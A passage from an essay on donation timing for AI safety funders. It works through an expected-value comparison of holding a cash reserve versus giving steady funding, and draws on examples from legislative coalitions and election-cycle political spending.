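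Holding a reserve has a downside even if the money keeps its value, because groups that could have used it go without. Suppose a donor sees a 30% chance that a window for especially effective spending will open next year, and thinks that otherwise money given a year late does 30% less good. If a dollar spent in the window does twice as much good as a dollar given now, each reserved dollar is worth 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 1.09 dollars given now, so holding the reserve is slightly better. If it does only 1.5 times as much good, each reserved dollar is worth 0.94, and giving now is better. The two options are equal when a dollar spent in the window does 1.7 times as much good.

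How well emergency money works depends on who is there to spend it. If ARI had not built its coalition of state legislators before the 2025 defence bill fight, a donor with $10 million in cash could have paid for advertisements but could not have obtained the legislators' signatures.

Election campaigns have the same difficulty. Quirk points out that donors expect a campaign to spend everything on the coming election, so political organisations grow before each vote and shrink after it. Money given in a quiet year helps them keep experienced staff. But a shortage of cash was not what held back the AI super PACs in autumn 2026.

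Most safety donors should therefore put steady funding ahead of a reserve, at least until the groups they trust can no longer hire good people at a reasonable pace. They give up little by also keeping enough cash to support a few candidates each cycle. The best reason to hold a larger reserve is that good organisations have already told the donor what they would do with another million dollars at a week's notice.
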